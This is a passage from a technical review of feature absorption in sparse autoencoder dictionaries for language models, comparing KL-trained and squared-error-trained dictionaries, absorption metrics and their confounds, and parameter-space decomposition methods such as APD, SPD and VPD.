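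Shrinking is the simplest case. The table applies the length ratios of Braun and colleagues' KL-only dictionaries, 0.67 at layer 2 and 0.15 at layer 10, to the "silver" token. The main latent is off, and the "silver" latent supplies nearly all of the dictionary's output along the probe. The calculation assumes that the output shrinks as much along the letter's direction as it does elsewhere.

| Scale | "Silver" latent writes | Share of $a \cdot p$ | Ablation effect | Original rate | Full absorption | *SAEBench* fraction |
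|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 72% | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 4.8 | 48% | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.15 | 1.1 | 11% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The "silver" latent has absorbed the letter to the same degree in every row. At the smallest scale, both yes-or-no measures fail to detect this absorption because they require a minimum contribution or effect. The *SAEBench* fraction stays the same because it compares latents only with one another, so a common scale factor cancels. A KL-only dictionary on a late layer could therefore get a low rate on the yes-or-no measures without having absorbed any less.

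KL training may also change the direction along which the dictionary writes the letter. Later layers might use a direction whose cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.5, because the probe also picks up properties that correlate with the letter. A KL-trained dictionary could write the letter only along the direction those layers use. They would still receive all the letter information they use, but the projection onto the probe would capture only half of it. The score could rise or fall, depending on whether the main latents or the specific ones lose more of their projection onto the probe.

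The decoder bias distorts the shares even without KL. Suppose S-words have an average projection of 10 on the probe and other words average 4. A dictionary can supply the common 4 through its bias and the other 6 through its latents. The reconstruction is perfect, but the latents' share is only 60%. A dictionary trained with another objective may learn a different bias, which would change the shares.

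All three problems are inferences. Training a second probe on the reconstructions would help tell them apart. If it recognises S-words about as well as the first probe, the dictionary has preserved the information about the letter, possibly at another scale or in another direction. If it performs much worse, the dictionary has probably lost that information.

### Letters that no latent tracks

A k-sparse probe always returns a best latent, even if no latent tracks the parent feature well. The test then treats that latent as the parent's, although absorption is a useful description only when some latent appears to track the parent.

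A latent that fires too widely can get a good score. Imagine 1,000 test tokens, of which 100 start with S:

| | S-words caught | Other words caught | F1 | Highest possible absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow latent | 80 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Broad latent | 95 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 0.34 | 5% |

The broad latent is a poor detector of S, but it has few misses, and the original rate counts only misses. Chanin and colleagues found such latents at high L0.

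The border between splitting and absorption also moves, because the same 0.03 gain in F1 is easier to reach when the main latent is poor. This makes the test more lenient for weaker dictionaries. Suppose a specific latent catches 3% of S-words and never fires on anything else. If the main latent catches 80% of S-words with perfect precision, adding the specific latent raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.907. That gain is below 0.03, so the specific latent doesn't become a main latent, and the test can count it as absorbing. If the main latent catches only 10%, the same addition raises F1 from 0.182 to 0.230, so the specific latent becomes a main latent and its words stop counting as misses.

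The score can also overstate absorption. *SAEBench* allows at most ten main latents per letter. If a dictionary has hundreds of latents for single S-words but no general S-latent, most of the single-word latents fall outside the main set and count as absorbing, even though there is no general latent for them to absorb from.

The selection rule causes these effects, but dictionaries do sometimes lack a latent for a general concept. In a separate test on ten concept families, such as weekdays and colours, Dalili and Mahdavi used only latents that fired on at least half of a family's examples with a precision of at least 0.2. At an L0 of 240, a BatchTopK dictionary with 12,288 latents had such a latent for only seven of the families. Their absorption score screens letters only by the probe's F1, so a letter can still count even if its main latent is poor.

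A comparison should therefore report the precision and recall of the main latents for each letter. It could also recompute the score using only the letters for which both dictionaries have a main latent with an F1 above a threshold chosen in advance.

### Weak firing caused by the sparsity penalty

A penalty on firing strengths makes latents fire more weakly than the best reconstruction would require. Dalili and Mahdavi work out the size of this effect for a dictionary with orthogonal decoder directions of length one, when the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the total firing strength. If exact reconstruction needs strength $s$, the best strength is

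$$z = \max(s-\lambda,\,0).$$

Every active latent loses the same amount, so a weak latent loses a larger share of its strength than a strong one. In partial absorption, the main latent is the weak one. For example, on the "silver" token, the main latent might be at 3 and the "silver" latent at 45, with unrelated latents ignored.

| Strength removed from each latent | Main latent writes | "Silver" latent writes | Fraction | Original rate |
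|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The "silver" latent writes slightly less in each row, so it hasn't absorbed more. But the fraction rises, and the absorption counted by the original rate goes from zero to a full case. These numbers only sketch the effect, because real decoder directions aren't orthogonal. No experiment on language-model dictionaries has yet separated this effect from absorption.

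The bias matters when the objectives shrink firing by different amounts or when only one of the dictionaries has a penalty that shrinks firing. TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries have no such penalty. KL-only dictionaries with a penalty shrink firing far more overall than standard ones, so they may also be more likely to lose weakly firing main latents.

Shrinkage weakens the S-latent on all S-words, while absorption weakens it only on words such as "short". To tell them apart, a researcher could compare a main latent's strength on different words, using the same dictionary throughout. A researcher could also keep the same latents active on each token, refit their strengths without the penalty, and recompute the score. Weakness that came only from the penalty should disappear.

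### Several latents sharing the letter

The original absorption rate and full absorption both count absorption only when one absorbing latent dominates. An objective that spreads the letter information over more latents can therefore score lower on both without absorbing less.

A score that allows for a few absorbing latents can still miss absorption spread across more of them. Suppose six latents each supply 12% of the activation's projection, for a total of 72%. The best three supply 36%, which is below the 40% that Dalili and Mahdavi require for their fraction, so the token scores 0. If four latents supply 18% each, the total is still 72%, but the best three supply 54%, so the token scores 1 when the main latent is off.

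The number of latents that share a feature can change abruptly with L0. Dalili and Mahdavi trained TopK dictionaries on artificial features that each occupied between one and 16 dimensions, and counted how many latents accounted for 90% of a feature's representation. When they lowered L0 from 64 to 32, the count rose from 32 to 647 for 16-dimensional features but stayed at about eight for four-dimensional ones. The reconstructed share of the 16-dimensional features' variance also fell from 93% to 47%, so this is an extreme case. The experiment concerns the splitting of complex features and doesn't demonstrate shared absorption of a letter.

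Someone comparing two objectives could compute the absorption fraction allowing at most one absorbing latent, then at most three, then any number, while keeping the minimum contribution fixed. If the ranking changes, the dictionaries differ at least partly in how many latents share the absorption. Ablating all the candidate latents together would then show whether they jointly carry the letter information.

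### Less absorption and more hedging

Feature hedging is another way for a dictionary to mix features. It occurs when a dictionary has a latent for one of two correlated features but none for the other. Adding some of the missing feature to the existing latent lowers the average squared error, so training does that, and the latent no longer represents one feature. *Feature Hedging* contrasts the two failures:

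| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Features with their own latents | parent and child | only one of the two |
| Cause | sparsity | squared error |
| Where the mixing appears | differently in encoder and decoder | about equally in both |
| In a wider dictionary | worse | better |
| Relation it needs | hierarchy | correlation |

The simplest demonstration used a dictionary with one latent. The parent feature was present in 25% of activations and the child in a fifth of those. The latent learned the parent plus about a quarter as much of the child. This is close to what a direct calculation gives. Without bias terms, the best single direction is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

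$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25 & 0.05\\ 0.05 & 0.05\end{pmatrix},$$

whose entries are the probabilities that each feature, or both together, are present. The eigenvector contains 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent.

Raising the sparsity penalty did not remove the mixing when the child feature never appeared without the parent, because the mixed latent fired no more often than a clean one. When the child could also appear alone, a high enough penalty removed the mixing. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent learned a negative component of the second feature.

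Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent's encoder, which keeps the parent's latent from firing on the child's examples. Hedging adds some of that direction to the encoder, so the latent fires more strongly on them. A dictionary with more hedging can therefore have fewer misses and a better absorption score, even though its S-latent adds a little of the "short" direction to the reconstruction of every S-word.

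To measure hedging in language-model dictionaries, *Feature Hedging* adds 64 latents to a trained dictionary, trains the original and the extended version on the same further text, and compares the directions of the old latents. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. With $\delta_i$ as the difference between the two versions of old latent $i$, the hedging degree is

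$$h=\frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{new})\|-\|\mathrm{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{rand})\|\Big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of old latents. The first term projects $\delta_i$ onto the span of the new latents, and the second projects it onto the span of 64 random ones. Subtracting the second term removes the amount expected by chance.

On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer and never reached zero, even at 65,536. L0 affected hedging much less than width did. In a test that added a single latent, the new latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that pages often use to link style sheets.

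The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka dictionary protect general latents from absorption, but they hedge because they are narrow. To study this trade-off, *Feature Hedging* gives each level's loss a weight. In a toy dictionary with one parent and three equally common children, the weight $\beta$ applied to an inner level that held only the parent's latent. With $\beta=0$, which is standard training, the children absorbed the parent. When the inner level's loss alone determined the parent's latent, that latent hedged. At $\beta=0.25$, the two effects roughly cancelled and the dictionary was almost perfect. When the children had unequal frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. At the best value, the parent's latent still hedged slightly towards the most common child, and the rarest child still absorbed the parent slightly.

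The experiment on Gemma-2-2B used BatchTopK dictionaries with five levels, an L0 of 40 and ten seeds per setting. Each level's weight was a fixed multiple of the next larger level's, so a multiplier of 0 gave a standard dictionary and 1 an ordinary Matryoshka one. A multiplier of about 0.75 scored better than both on splitting, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and still did well on absorption. Spurious correlation removal improved at higher multipliers. The paper has no explanation for this, as that metric should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation. The best training setting therefore depends on more than absorption, since reducing absorption further can make other scores worse.

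All of these dictionaries were trained with squared error, so the effect of KL on hedging can only be inferred. Under KL alone, mixing in a missing feature lowers the loss only if that feature affects the output. The incentive to hedge could therefore vanish for some features and grow for others. Adding new latents to each dictionary and continuing to train it on its own loss would give a hedging degree to report alongside its absorption score.

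### Spelling and other hierarchies

First letters may also be an unusual kind of parent feature. Researchers can check this with Dalili and Mahdavi's test on concept families, which covers weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals, with four to 16 members per family. The words come from ordinary text instead of spelling prompts. They train a linear probe for each family to tell its members from other tokens, and otherwise score absorption as in their first-letter test.

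The table gives the mean absorption fraction in percent for GPT-2 dictionaries with 24,576 decoder directions, averaged over three seeds. The subspace dictionary is Dalili and Mahdavi's own design, in which latents fire in groups of six.

| Dictionary | Letters, L0 60 | Families, L0 60 | Letters, L0 120 | Families, L0 120 | Letters, L0 240 | Families, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.6 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 52.7 | 23.1 | 54.3 |
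| BatchTopK | 9.1 | 48.8 | 25.3 | 55.2 | 32.4 | 65.9 |
| Matryoshka | 17.9 | 32.0 | 37.5 | 46.4 | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| Subspace | 10.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 23.9 | 21.5 | 45.7 |

The rankings on letters only partly carry over to families. Matryoshka has the highest absorption fraction on letters at every L0, but on families it has the lowest of the three ordinary dictionaries at L0 values of 60 and 120. Someone who ran only the spelling test would therefore reject Matryoshka without seeing its better results on everyday concepts.

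The family scores are noisy, though. At an L0 of 120, Matryoshka's six-point lead over TopK means little because TopK's standard deviation across seeds is 18 points. Matryoshka's nine-point lead over BatchTopK is more convincing, since their standard deviations are 3.6 and 1.4 points. Small families probably add to the noise, because one absorbed member in a family of four can account for about a quarter of the examples, while a letter has many words. The reversal also depends on width, since with 12,288 latents the three ordinary dictionaries have nearly equal family scores at both of these L0 values.

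The subspace dictionary's large advantage on families comes partly from the scoring. The family test counts a whole group as one unit, so a group that represents all the weekdays can't absorb from itself, whereas the letter test scores latents one at a time. For subspace dictionaries with an L0 of 30 and 12,288 decoder directions, increasing the group size from two to six lowered the family fraction from 19.3% to 7.9% but raised the letter fraction from 7.7% to 14.9%.

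The letter results also conflict with *SAEBench*, where Matryoshka had the least absorption on Gemma-2-2B. The model and the scoring rules both differ. The rules affect the ranking, because on letters at an L0 of 60, Matryoshka has a higher absorption fraction than TopK but lower full absorption at all three widths Dalili and Mahdavi tested.

The second test is even more important when a comparison involves KL. Knowing that a word is a weekday probably helps predict the following text more than knowing its first letter, so KL training may preserve information about weekdays better than information about spelling. If so, a letter score would be weak evidence about the concepts that a KL-trained dictionary represents best.

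### What to report beside absorption

Reporting five quantities would make most of these problems visible. Most of the five can be computed from data the absorption test already produces, and all are more useful reported separately for each letter than as a single average.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | active latents per token, on web text and on the test words | a score that differs because of sparsity |
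| Live latents | latents that fire at least once on a large sample of text | a dictionary that is narrower than its stated width |
| Main-latent F1 | F1 of the main latents together, with precision and recall | a "main latent" that doesn't track the letter |
| Share of the probe direction reconstructed | the ratio $R$ below | a letter that the dictionary has shrunk or dropped |
| Unexplained misses | words the probe gets right on which every main latent is off and no latent passes the absorption checks, as a share of the probe's true positives | a low score that comes from losing the letter |

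For the fourth, comparing words that start with the letter with words that don't avoids the trouble with the decoder bias:

$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{S}[\hat a\cdot p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{not }S}[\hat a\cdot p]}{\mathbb{E}_{S}[a\cdot p]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{not }S}[a\cdot p]}.$$

Each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the test words of that kind. A constant bias cancels, so a perfect reconstruction gives $R = 1$ regardless of how it is split between the dictionary's bias and its latents. A low $R$ can mean a smaller scale, a changed direction or lost letter information, and the second probe helps distinguish these. In the invented example, reporting dictionary B's 4% absorption alongside its 16% unexplained misses would keep readers from mistaking B for an improvement on A.

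## What do comparisons of KL-trained and standard dictionaries show?

In the most direct comparison, Karvonen found that dictionaries trained from a random start on KL and squared error together did notably worse on absorption than dictionaries that had learned their latents from squared error. All of those dictionaries had squared error in their loss, so the experiment doesn't show how KL alone would affect absorption. Karvonen, Braun and colleagues, and Chen (2025, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*) have each trained dictionaries on KL alone, but none of them reports an absorption score for one.

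| Comparison | Loss containing KL | What it trains | Effect on absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen, from scratch | KL and squared error | a new dictionary, 500 million tokens | notably worse |
| Karvonen, fine-tuning | KL and squared error | an existing dictionary, 15 million tokens | none described in the text |
| Chen, adapters | KL | the language model, with the dictionary frozen | 0.210, against 0.205 without |
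| Chen, end-to-end | KL only | a new dictionary | not reported |
| Braun and colleagues | KL only, or KL and later-layer squared error | a new dictionary | not measured |

### Three ways to use 500 million tokens

Karvonen's first experiment used TopK dictionaries with 65k latents on Gemma-2-2B. The number of active latents, K, was 20, 40, 80 or 160, and there were three training schedules:

- 475 million tokens of squared error only
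- squared error followed by KL+MSE fine-tuning on the last 25 million of 500 million tokens
- 500 million tokens of KL and squared error together, which Karvonen calls end-to-end training

The design removes some of the usual confounds. These are TopK dictionaries, so L0 can't explain a difference at a given K, even on the words in the spelling test. The dictionaries also had the same width and were trained on the same text in the same order. The first schedule is 25 million tokens shorter than the others, but this probably matters little, because many metrics in the runs that *SAEBench* tracked had reached most of their final value by 50 million tokens.

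At K of 40, 80 and 160, the fine-tuned dictionaries preserved the model's predictions at least as well as the end-to-end ones, in about half the training time. This was measured by how much the model's cross-entropy loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose when the reconstruction replaced the activation. The end-to-end dictionaries did notably worse on absorption and three other metrics. Two of these were the deletion-based tests, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The third, RAVEL, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related facts, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still giving its language as French.

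In the text, Karvonen describes the end-to-end results as lower performance, which means more absorption as the benchmark measures it. The charts probably follow *SAEBench* in plotting absorption so that higher is better, but the finding doesn't depend on this. The text doesn't give the size of the gap or specify whether it appeared at every K.

Karvonen mentions no repeated runs with different seeds, but the four K values provide some replication. If the training schedule made no difference, the end-to-end dictionary would be the worst of the three at all four values in only about one of 81 experiments. A gap at only two of the four would be much weaker evidence.

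The experiment is also less informative at the two extremes of K. At K = 20, the fine-tuned dictionary preserved predictions less well than the end-to-end one and hadn't finished converging. This makes the two dictionaries hardest to compare at the sparsest setting, where a remedy would be most useful because standard dictionaries on this model show the most absorption at low L0.

At 160, training on squared error alone preserved predictions as well as end-to-end training or slightly better. Karvonen suggests that squared error is easier to optimise and is sufficient when many latents can fire. A dictionary trained on KL for 500 million tokens should preserve predictions better than one trained without KL. It didn't, which suggests that the training run didn't get close to the best dictionary for its loss. If so, unfinished optimisation could also explain the poor absorption score, which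 would then be weak evidence about which dictionary the loss favours.

### How the two losses share each step

Karvonen's mixed loss rescales KL on every batch to match the squared error. To see what this does to training, let $M$ be the squared error and $D$ the KL, so that $\alpha=M/D$ if we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training has to treat $\alpha$ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. Otherwise $\alpha D$ would simply equal $M$, and KL would drop out of the loss. The gradient is then

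$$\tfrac12\left(\nabla M+\frac{M}{D}\nabla D\right)=\frac{M}{2}\,\nabla\left(\log M+\log D\right).$$

A 1% cut in KL therefore counts as much as a 1% cut in squared error, whatever their relative sizes. Suppose $M=100$ and $D=0.5$, which makes $\alpha=200$ and the loss 100. If training lowers $D$ to 0.4 and leaves $M$ unchanged, $\alpha$ rises to 250 and the loss is still 100. The loss always equals the squared error, so researchers have to track KL separately to see whether it is improving.

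With this balancing, an unusual passage could produce an extreme weight, particularly when each batch contains only one passage. But Karvonen saw only minor fluctuations in $\alpha$ between batches, and no loss of final performance from recomputing it each time.

The averaging also halves the weight on squared error. The KL term makes up for this only in directions that affect the model's output. For other directions, in a ReLU dictionary with an unchanged sparsity penalty, halving the weight on error has the same effect as doubling the penalty. A TopK dictionary has no sparsity penalty, but only K latents can be active at once, and the mixed loss favours those that affect the output. Latents that represent first letters may often be excluded as a result.

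### Absorbed letters or lost letters?

The *SAEBench* fraction can also count a word as absorbed when the dictionary has failed to represent the word's first letter at all. The end-to-end dictionaries could therefore have scored badly because they lost first-letter information, because specific latents absorbed it, or both. Karvonen reports no measurement that would distinguish these explanations, such as the share of the letter direction that each dictionary reconstructs.

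The results on other metrics make it less likely that lost information is the whole explanation. RAVEL tests facts such as a city's country and language, which help predict text about the city. Training on KL should therefore preserve these facts, but the end-to-end dictionaries also did worse on RAVEL. They seem to have had a wider problem giving concepts their own latents, and absorption may be part of it.

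It is also unclear whether a difference in the number of live latents explains the result. Narrower dictionaries usually absorb less, so this could be the explanation only if end-to-end training left more latents alive than standard training. On GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that it left more alive in some comparisons and fewer in others.

### Did unshuffled text do the harm?

Standard training can collect activations from many passages and shuffle them. For its dictionaries, *SAEBench* drew batches of 2,048 activations at random from a store of 250,000. With passages of 1,024 tokens, each batch mixes text from well over a hundred passages. KL training can't shuffle activations this way, because the model's later layers need the whole passage to make their predictions. In Karvonen's experiment, each batch was a single passage of 1,024 tokens. Neighbouring tokens tend to share a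 topic and style, so such a batch is less varied than its size suggests.

Karvonen suggests that these correlations may have degraded the scores and that larger batches might reduce the effect. It isn't clear whether this refers only to the modest drops in targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal during KL fine-tuning, which the paper mentions just before, or also to the poor end-to-end scores. If it includes the end-to-end scores, correlated batches that were harmful regardless of the loss would not explain the gap between the schedules. All three schedules used the same unshuffled text, so the dictionaries trained on squared error would have been harmed too.

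Correlated batches could still do more harm under KL. With squared error, each token's reconstruction affects only the loss at that token, whereas with KL a poor reconstruction also affects predictions at later positions through attention. Errors within a passage therefore depend on one another, and a batch with only one passage gives training little else to average over. This mechanism is plausible but untested.

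Karvonen compared batch sizes by fine-tuning existing TopK dictionaries with 65k latents on 25 million tokens. Batches of 2 passages and batches of 32 gave nearly the same benchmark results, with only insignificant differences. This is decent evidence that correlations within a batch do little damage in a short fine-tuning run. But those dictionaries had already learned their latents from shuffled activations. End-to-end training uses KL from the start, while the latents are still forming, and a bias in the batches would then have the most influence on which concepts get a latent.

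A random start may cause problems even with perfectly varied batches. Early in training, the reconstruction is nearly useless, and a gradient that has passed through many later layers may be a poor guide to improving it. Squared error gives a direct signal from the first step. The learning rate may also have contributed. Karvonen found that lowering it towards zero was important for good fine-tuning results, but the experiment from scratch kept it constant at $5\times10^{-5}$. The *SAEBench* dictionaries started at $3\times10^{-4}$, six times as high, and reduced it over the last fifth of training. All three schedules used the same constant rate, which may not suit both losses equally well.

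Karvonen proposes repeating end-to-end training at several batch sizes. If absorption fell towards the standard level as batches grew, the correlations would be the cause. If it stayed high, the loss or the random start would be the more likely cause. Such experiments take a lot of compute. In one example, Karvonen estimates that training six dictionaries at a middle layer end to end can take up to 48 times as much language-model compute as standard training. A factor of four comes from the extra passes for KL, two from running the layers above the dictionary, and six from being unable to share stored activations among the dictionaries.

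### Fine-tuning dictionaries that already exist

In the second experiment, Karvonen took trained ReLU and TopK dictionaries with 16k or 65k latents from the *SAEBench* collection and fine-tuned them on KL and squared error for 15 million tokens. The L0 of ReLU dictionaries can drift when the loss changes, so a controller raised the sparsity penalty by 0.1% after any step on which too many latents fired and lowered it by 0.1% otherwise.

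The results depended on the architecture:

| Architecture | Metrics that improved | Metrics that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | sparse probing, RAVEL | spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation |
| TopK | spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation | RAVEL, unlearning |

Unlearning tests whether suppressing chosen latents can remove a model's knowledge of biology without damaging its other knowledge. The changes for TopK were smaller and less consistent than those for ReLU. On three of the metrics in the table, the two architectures' scores changed in opposite directions, so adding KL at the end of training has no uniform effect on how well latents match concepts. Karvonen doesn't describe a change in absorption for either architecture.

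Karvonen offers two reasons why the ReLU dictionaries changed more. They start out reconstructing activations less well, so they have more room to improve. Their sparsity penalty also makes latents fire too weakly, and KL training may correct some of this. The second reason would make any improvement in a ReLU dictionary's absorption score harder to interpret, because correcting weak firing can lower the score even when specific latents still carry as much of the letter as before.

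Other results from the same paper suggest that fine-tuning leaves absorption mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning reduced the damage to the model's cross-entropy by 20–50%, but Karvonen achieved more than half of that benefit by keeping the dictionary's weight matrices fixed and training a rank-two correction to them. This correction could move every latent's direction only within the same two dimensions. Removing absorption requires separate changes for thousands of pairs of latents and words. For example, the S-latent's encoder has to stop subtracting the direction for "short", and the T-latent's has to stop subtracting the direction for some other word. Two shared dimensions can't make all of these changes, so more than half of the improvement in predictions can be achieved without any general repair of absorption.

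Karvonen also compared the weights before and after full fine-tuning. In three of the four combinations of architecture and width, the decoder directions moved more than the encoder directions. The exception was the ReLU dictionary with 16k latents, where the encoder moved more. The encoder determines whether the parent's latent fires on a child's examples, so its smaller movement in the other three dictionaries also fits the idea that a fine-tuned dictionary inherits its gaps.

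Karvonen also compared the mixed loss with KL alone by fine-tuning a TopK dictionary with 65k latents and K of 80. The effect on predictions was almost the same, but KL alone gave much worse squared error. Even when fine-tuning starts from a well-trained dictionary, the latents can evidently move away from the original activations without improving the output. Karvonen doesn't report absorption for this comparison, so we can't tell whether that movement changes which latent carries a letter.

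### Adapting the model to a frozen dictionary

Chen kept the encoder and decoder of an MSE-trained dictionary fixed and changed the language model instead. With the dictionary in place, Chen trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to the model's weight matrices, to reduce the KL divergence between the model's predictions and its original ones.

The absorption score was 0.205 without the adapters and 0.210 with them (lower is better). The difference is probably too small to interpret, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if KL helped. A frozen dictionary's score can change only if the model's activations change or the evaluation varies, so a large effect would have been surprising.

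Chen's result is still useful to compare with Karvonen's, because both methods improve the same predictions. Karvonen found that combining adapters with fine-tuning improved very little on fine-tuning alone, and concluded that MSE-trained dictionaries have a common source of error that is easy to correct. In Chen's experiment, improving the predictions left the absorption score almost unchanged.

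### What Braun and colleagues measured instead

Braun and colleagues published their work in 2024, before the absorption test existed. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small and evaluated them mainly on predictions and sparsity. Each dictionary had a ReLU encoder and 46,080 latents, and was trained with a penalty on firing strengths. The table shows five of the dictionaries from layer 6. A latent is live if it fired at least once over 500,000 tokens.

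| Training loss | L0 | Live latents | Increase in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26k | 0.144 |
| Squared error | 42.8 | 21k | 0.228 |
| KL only | 27.5 | 22k | 0.145 |
| KL only | 39.7 | 25k | 0.099 |
| KL and later-layer squared error | 36.8 | 15k | 0.124 |

KL training worked as designed. With about 40 latents active, the KL-only dictionary raised the model's loss less than half as much as the standard one did. Neither doubling the training data nor widening the dictionary to 76,800 latents noticeably helped the standard method.

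The table also shows that the choice of pair could decide an absorption comparison. The first and third dictionaries preserve predictions equally well, but the standard one uses two and a half times as many latents per token. Because the L0 trends are opposite on the two models, this pairing could make KL look better on GPT-2 small, and a similar one could make it look worse on Gemma-2-2B, for reasons unrelated to the objective. The second and fourth dictionaries are the fairer pair because they have nearly the same L0. Braun and colleagues released these dictionaries publicly, so testing them for absorption wouldn't require new training.

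Their evidence about feature splitting comes from decoder directions. For each latent, they found the highest cosine similarity with any other latent in the same dictionary, reasoning that a split concept leaves several latents with similar directions. Among layer 6 dictionaries that preserved predictions about equally well, this similarity was on average 0.166 higher in the standard dictionary than in the KL-only one, and 0.04 higher than in the variant with later-layer squared error. Both differences are far larger than their statistical uncertainty.

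However, the measure may not be a reliable indicator of splitting. Within each type of training, dictionaries with fewer live latents had more similar directions, even though smaller dictionaries should split concepts less. Braun and colleagues suggest that the similarity may depend more on sparsity or on how well the dictionary preserves predictions. The measure is even less reliable for absorption, because the nearest neighbour of the "short" latent is much more likely to be a latent for a related word than to be the S-latent.

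They also had a language model describe about 200 latents from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to predict how strongly each latent fires. Among dictionaries with similar L0, standard training and the later-layer variant scored about the same. Among dictionaries that preserved the original model's predictions equally well, the variant scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no significant difference at layer 10. But the descriptions and the tests both used text on which the latent fires strongly, so these scores can't reveal absorption.

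### Could a worse score mean a more faithful dictionary?

Karvonen raises the possibility that end-to-end dictionaries represent the model's computation more faithfully but do worse on current tests. The tests give higher scores to dictionaries whose concepts are cleanly separated and easy to describe, but the model may organise information less tidily. If so, a dictionary that reproduced that organisation would score lower.

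The published measurements give this idea little support. At three of the four K values, the end-to-end dictionaries preserved predictions no better than the fine-tuned ones, which scored better on absorption. Preserving predictions also isn't enough to show faithfulness. When Braun and colleagues compared dictionaries with similar effects on the output, the KL-only ones produced much larger activation errors at every later layer than the standard ones did. The model reached nearly the same predictions through different internal computations. Including squared error in the loss, as Karvonen did, should limit this difference, and measuring later-layer errors for the three training schedules would show whether it did.

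For first letters, a researcher could also test the idea in the model itself by removing the "starts with S" direction from the activation on "short" in ordinary text, doing the same for other S-words, and comparing how much the predictions change. If the effect on "short" is similar to the effect on the other words, the model uses the first letter there too, and an S-latent that doesn't fire on "short" misses part of the computation. If removing the direction changes nothing on "short" but matters for other S-words, the S-latent's failure to fire could reflect how the model works. That still wouldn't explain why a latent for "short" would add the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

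## Has absorption been measured in parameter-space decompositions?

Neither of the main studies that apply parameter decomposition to language models includes an absorption score. Bushnaq and colleagues compare VPD with other methods on reconstruction, interpretability, splitting and agreement between seeds. *Weights Read and Write Features*, from September 2026, tests interpretability, redundancy and weight editing. The argument for expecting less absorption therefore rests on how these methods train their components, but a short calculation suggests that the training criteria don't rule absorption out.

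### How APD, SPD and VPD choose components

The methods share three criteria. The components must add up to the model's weights, as few as possible should be needed on any given input, and each should be simple. A component is unneeded on an input if removing it leaves the model's output unchanged.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). Each APD component is a full set of weights, as large as the model's. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much every component affects the output, and keeps only those with the largest estimated effects. It trains the components so that the ones it keeps reproduce the original model's output. It also penalizes the singular values of the active components, which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions.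 This keeps the components simple by favouring matrices that act along only a few directions. Storing so many weights makes APD impractical for large networks.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, uses much smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices,

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top,$$

where component $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ from the input and writes the direction $u_c$ to the output. A second network, the causal importance function, predicts a value $g_c$ between 0 and 1 for each component on each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the component there. SPD then multiplies each component by a mask

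$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

with $r_c$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. A needed component stays at full strength, while an unneeded one can end up anywhere from absent to fully present. Training keeps the masked model's output close to the original and also pushes the importance values down. An unneeded component therefore has to be harmless at any strength and in any combination with other unneeded components.

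Random masks seldom hit the worst combination. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without searching for bad combinations, they could later find masks that made the output worse than random. VPD adds that search to training, using an adversary that adjusts the $r_c$ values to maximise the KL divergence from the original output. VPD also penalises components that are needed very often, and keeps a remainder for each matrix so that the components and remainder sum exactly to the original.

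| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | full set of weights | rank-one matrix | rank-one matrix |
| What identifies the needed components | gradients | a trained network | a trained network |
| Removal of unneeded components in training | all at once | random, often partial | random and adversarial |
| Simplicity | penalty on singular values | rank of one | rank of one, and a penalty on frequent use |

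VPD splits the 24 matrices in its four-layer model into 38,912 components. About 10,000 of them have a measurable effect, and an average of 205 are needed per token. Unneeded components are supposed to be removable in any combination, but the trained decomposition meets this requirement only approximately. When an adversary searched for a bad mask, the KL divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete resistance would be too strict, since an unrestricted adversary could add up many tiny interference effects that normally cancel.

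### Why weight components should split less

That requirement is the basis for the claim about feature splitting. Suppose the model has one mechanism that reads a direction, and a decomposition replaces it with ten near-copies, each marked as needed in a different context. On any input where the mechanism matters, all ten copies read the input. Training sets the nine copies marked as unneeded to arbitrary strengths, so the output is much too large. A dictionary avoids this problem because latents that don't fire contribute nothing.

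Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who developed SPD, tested a related idea on a toy network that compresses sparse, independent features into a shorter hidden vector and then reconstructs them. They inserted an identity matrix in the middle, which copies the hidden vector unchanged. This matrix performs one operation, whose rank equals the length of the hidden vector. A method that decomposes activations would find a direction for each feature at that point, which might suggest that the matrix has a separate mechanism for each. SPD instead recovered the matrix as a group of components that the network uses together, without adding more for the extra features. This is good evidence against one kind of splitting, but the toy features had no hierarchy, so the experiment could not test whether a child feature absorbs its parent.

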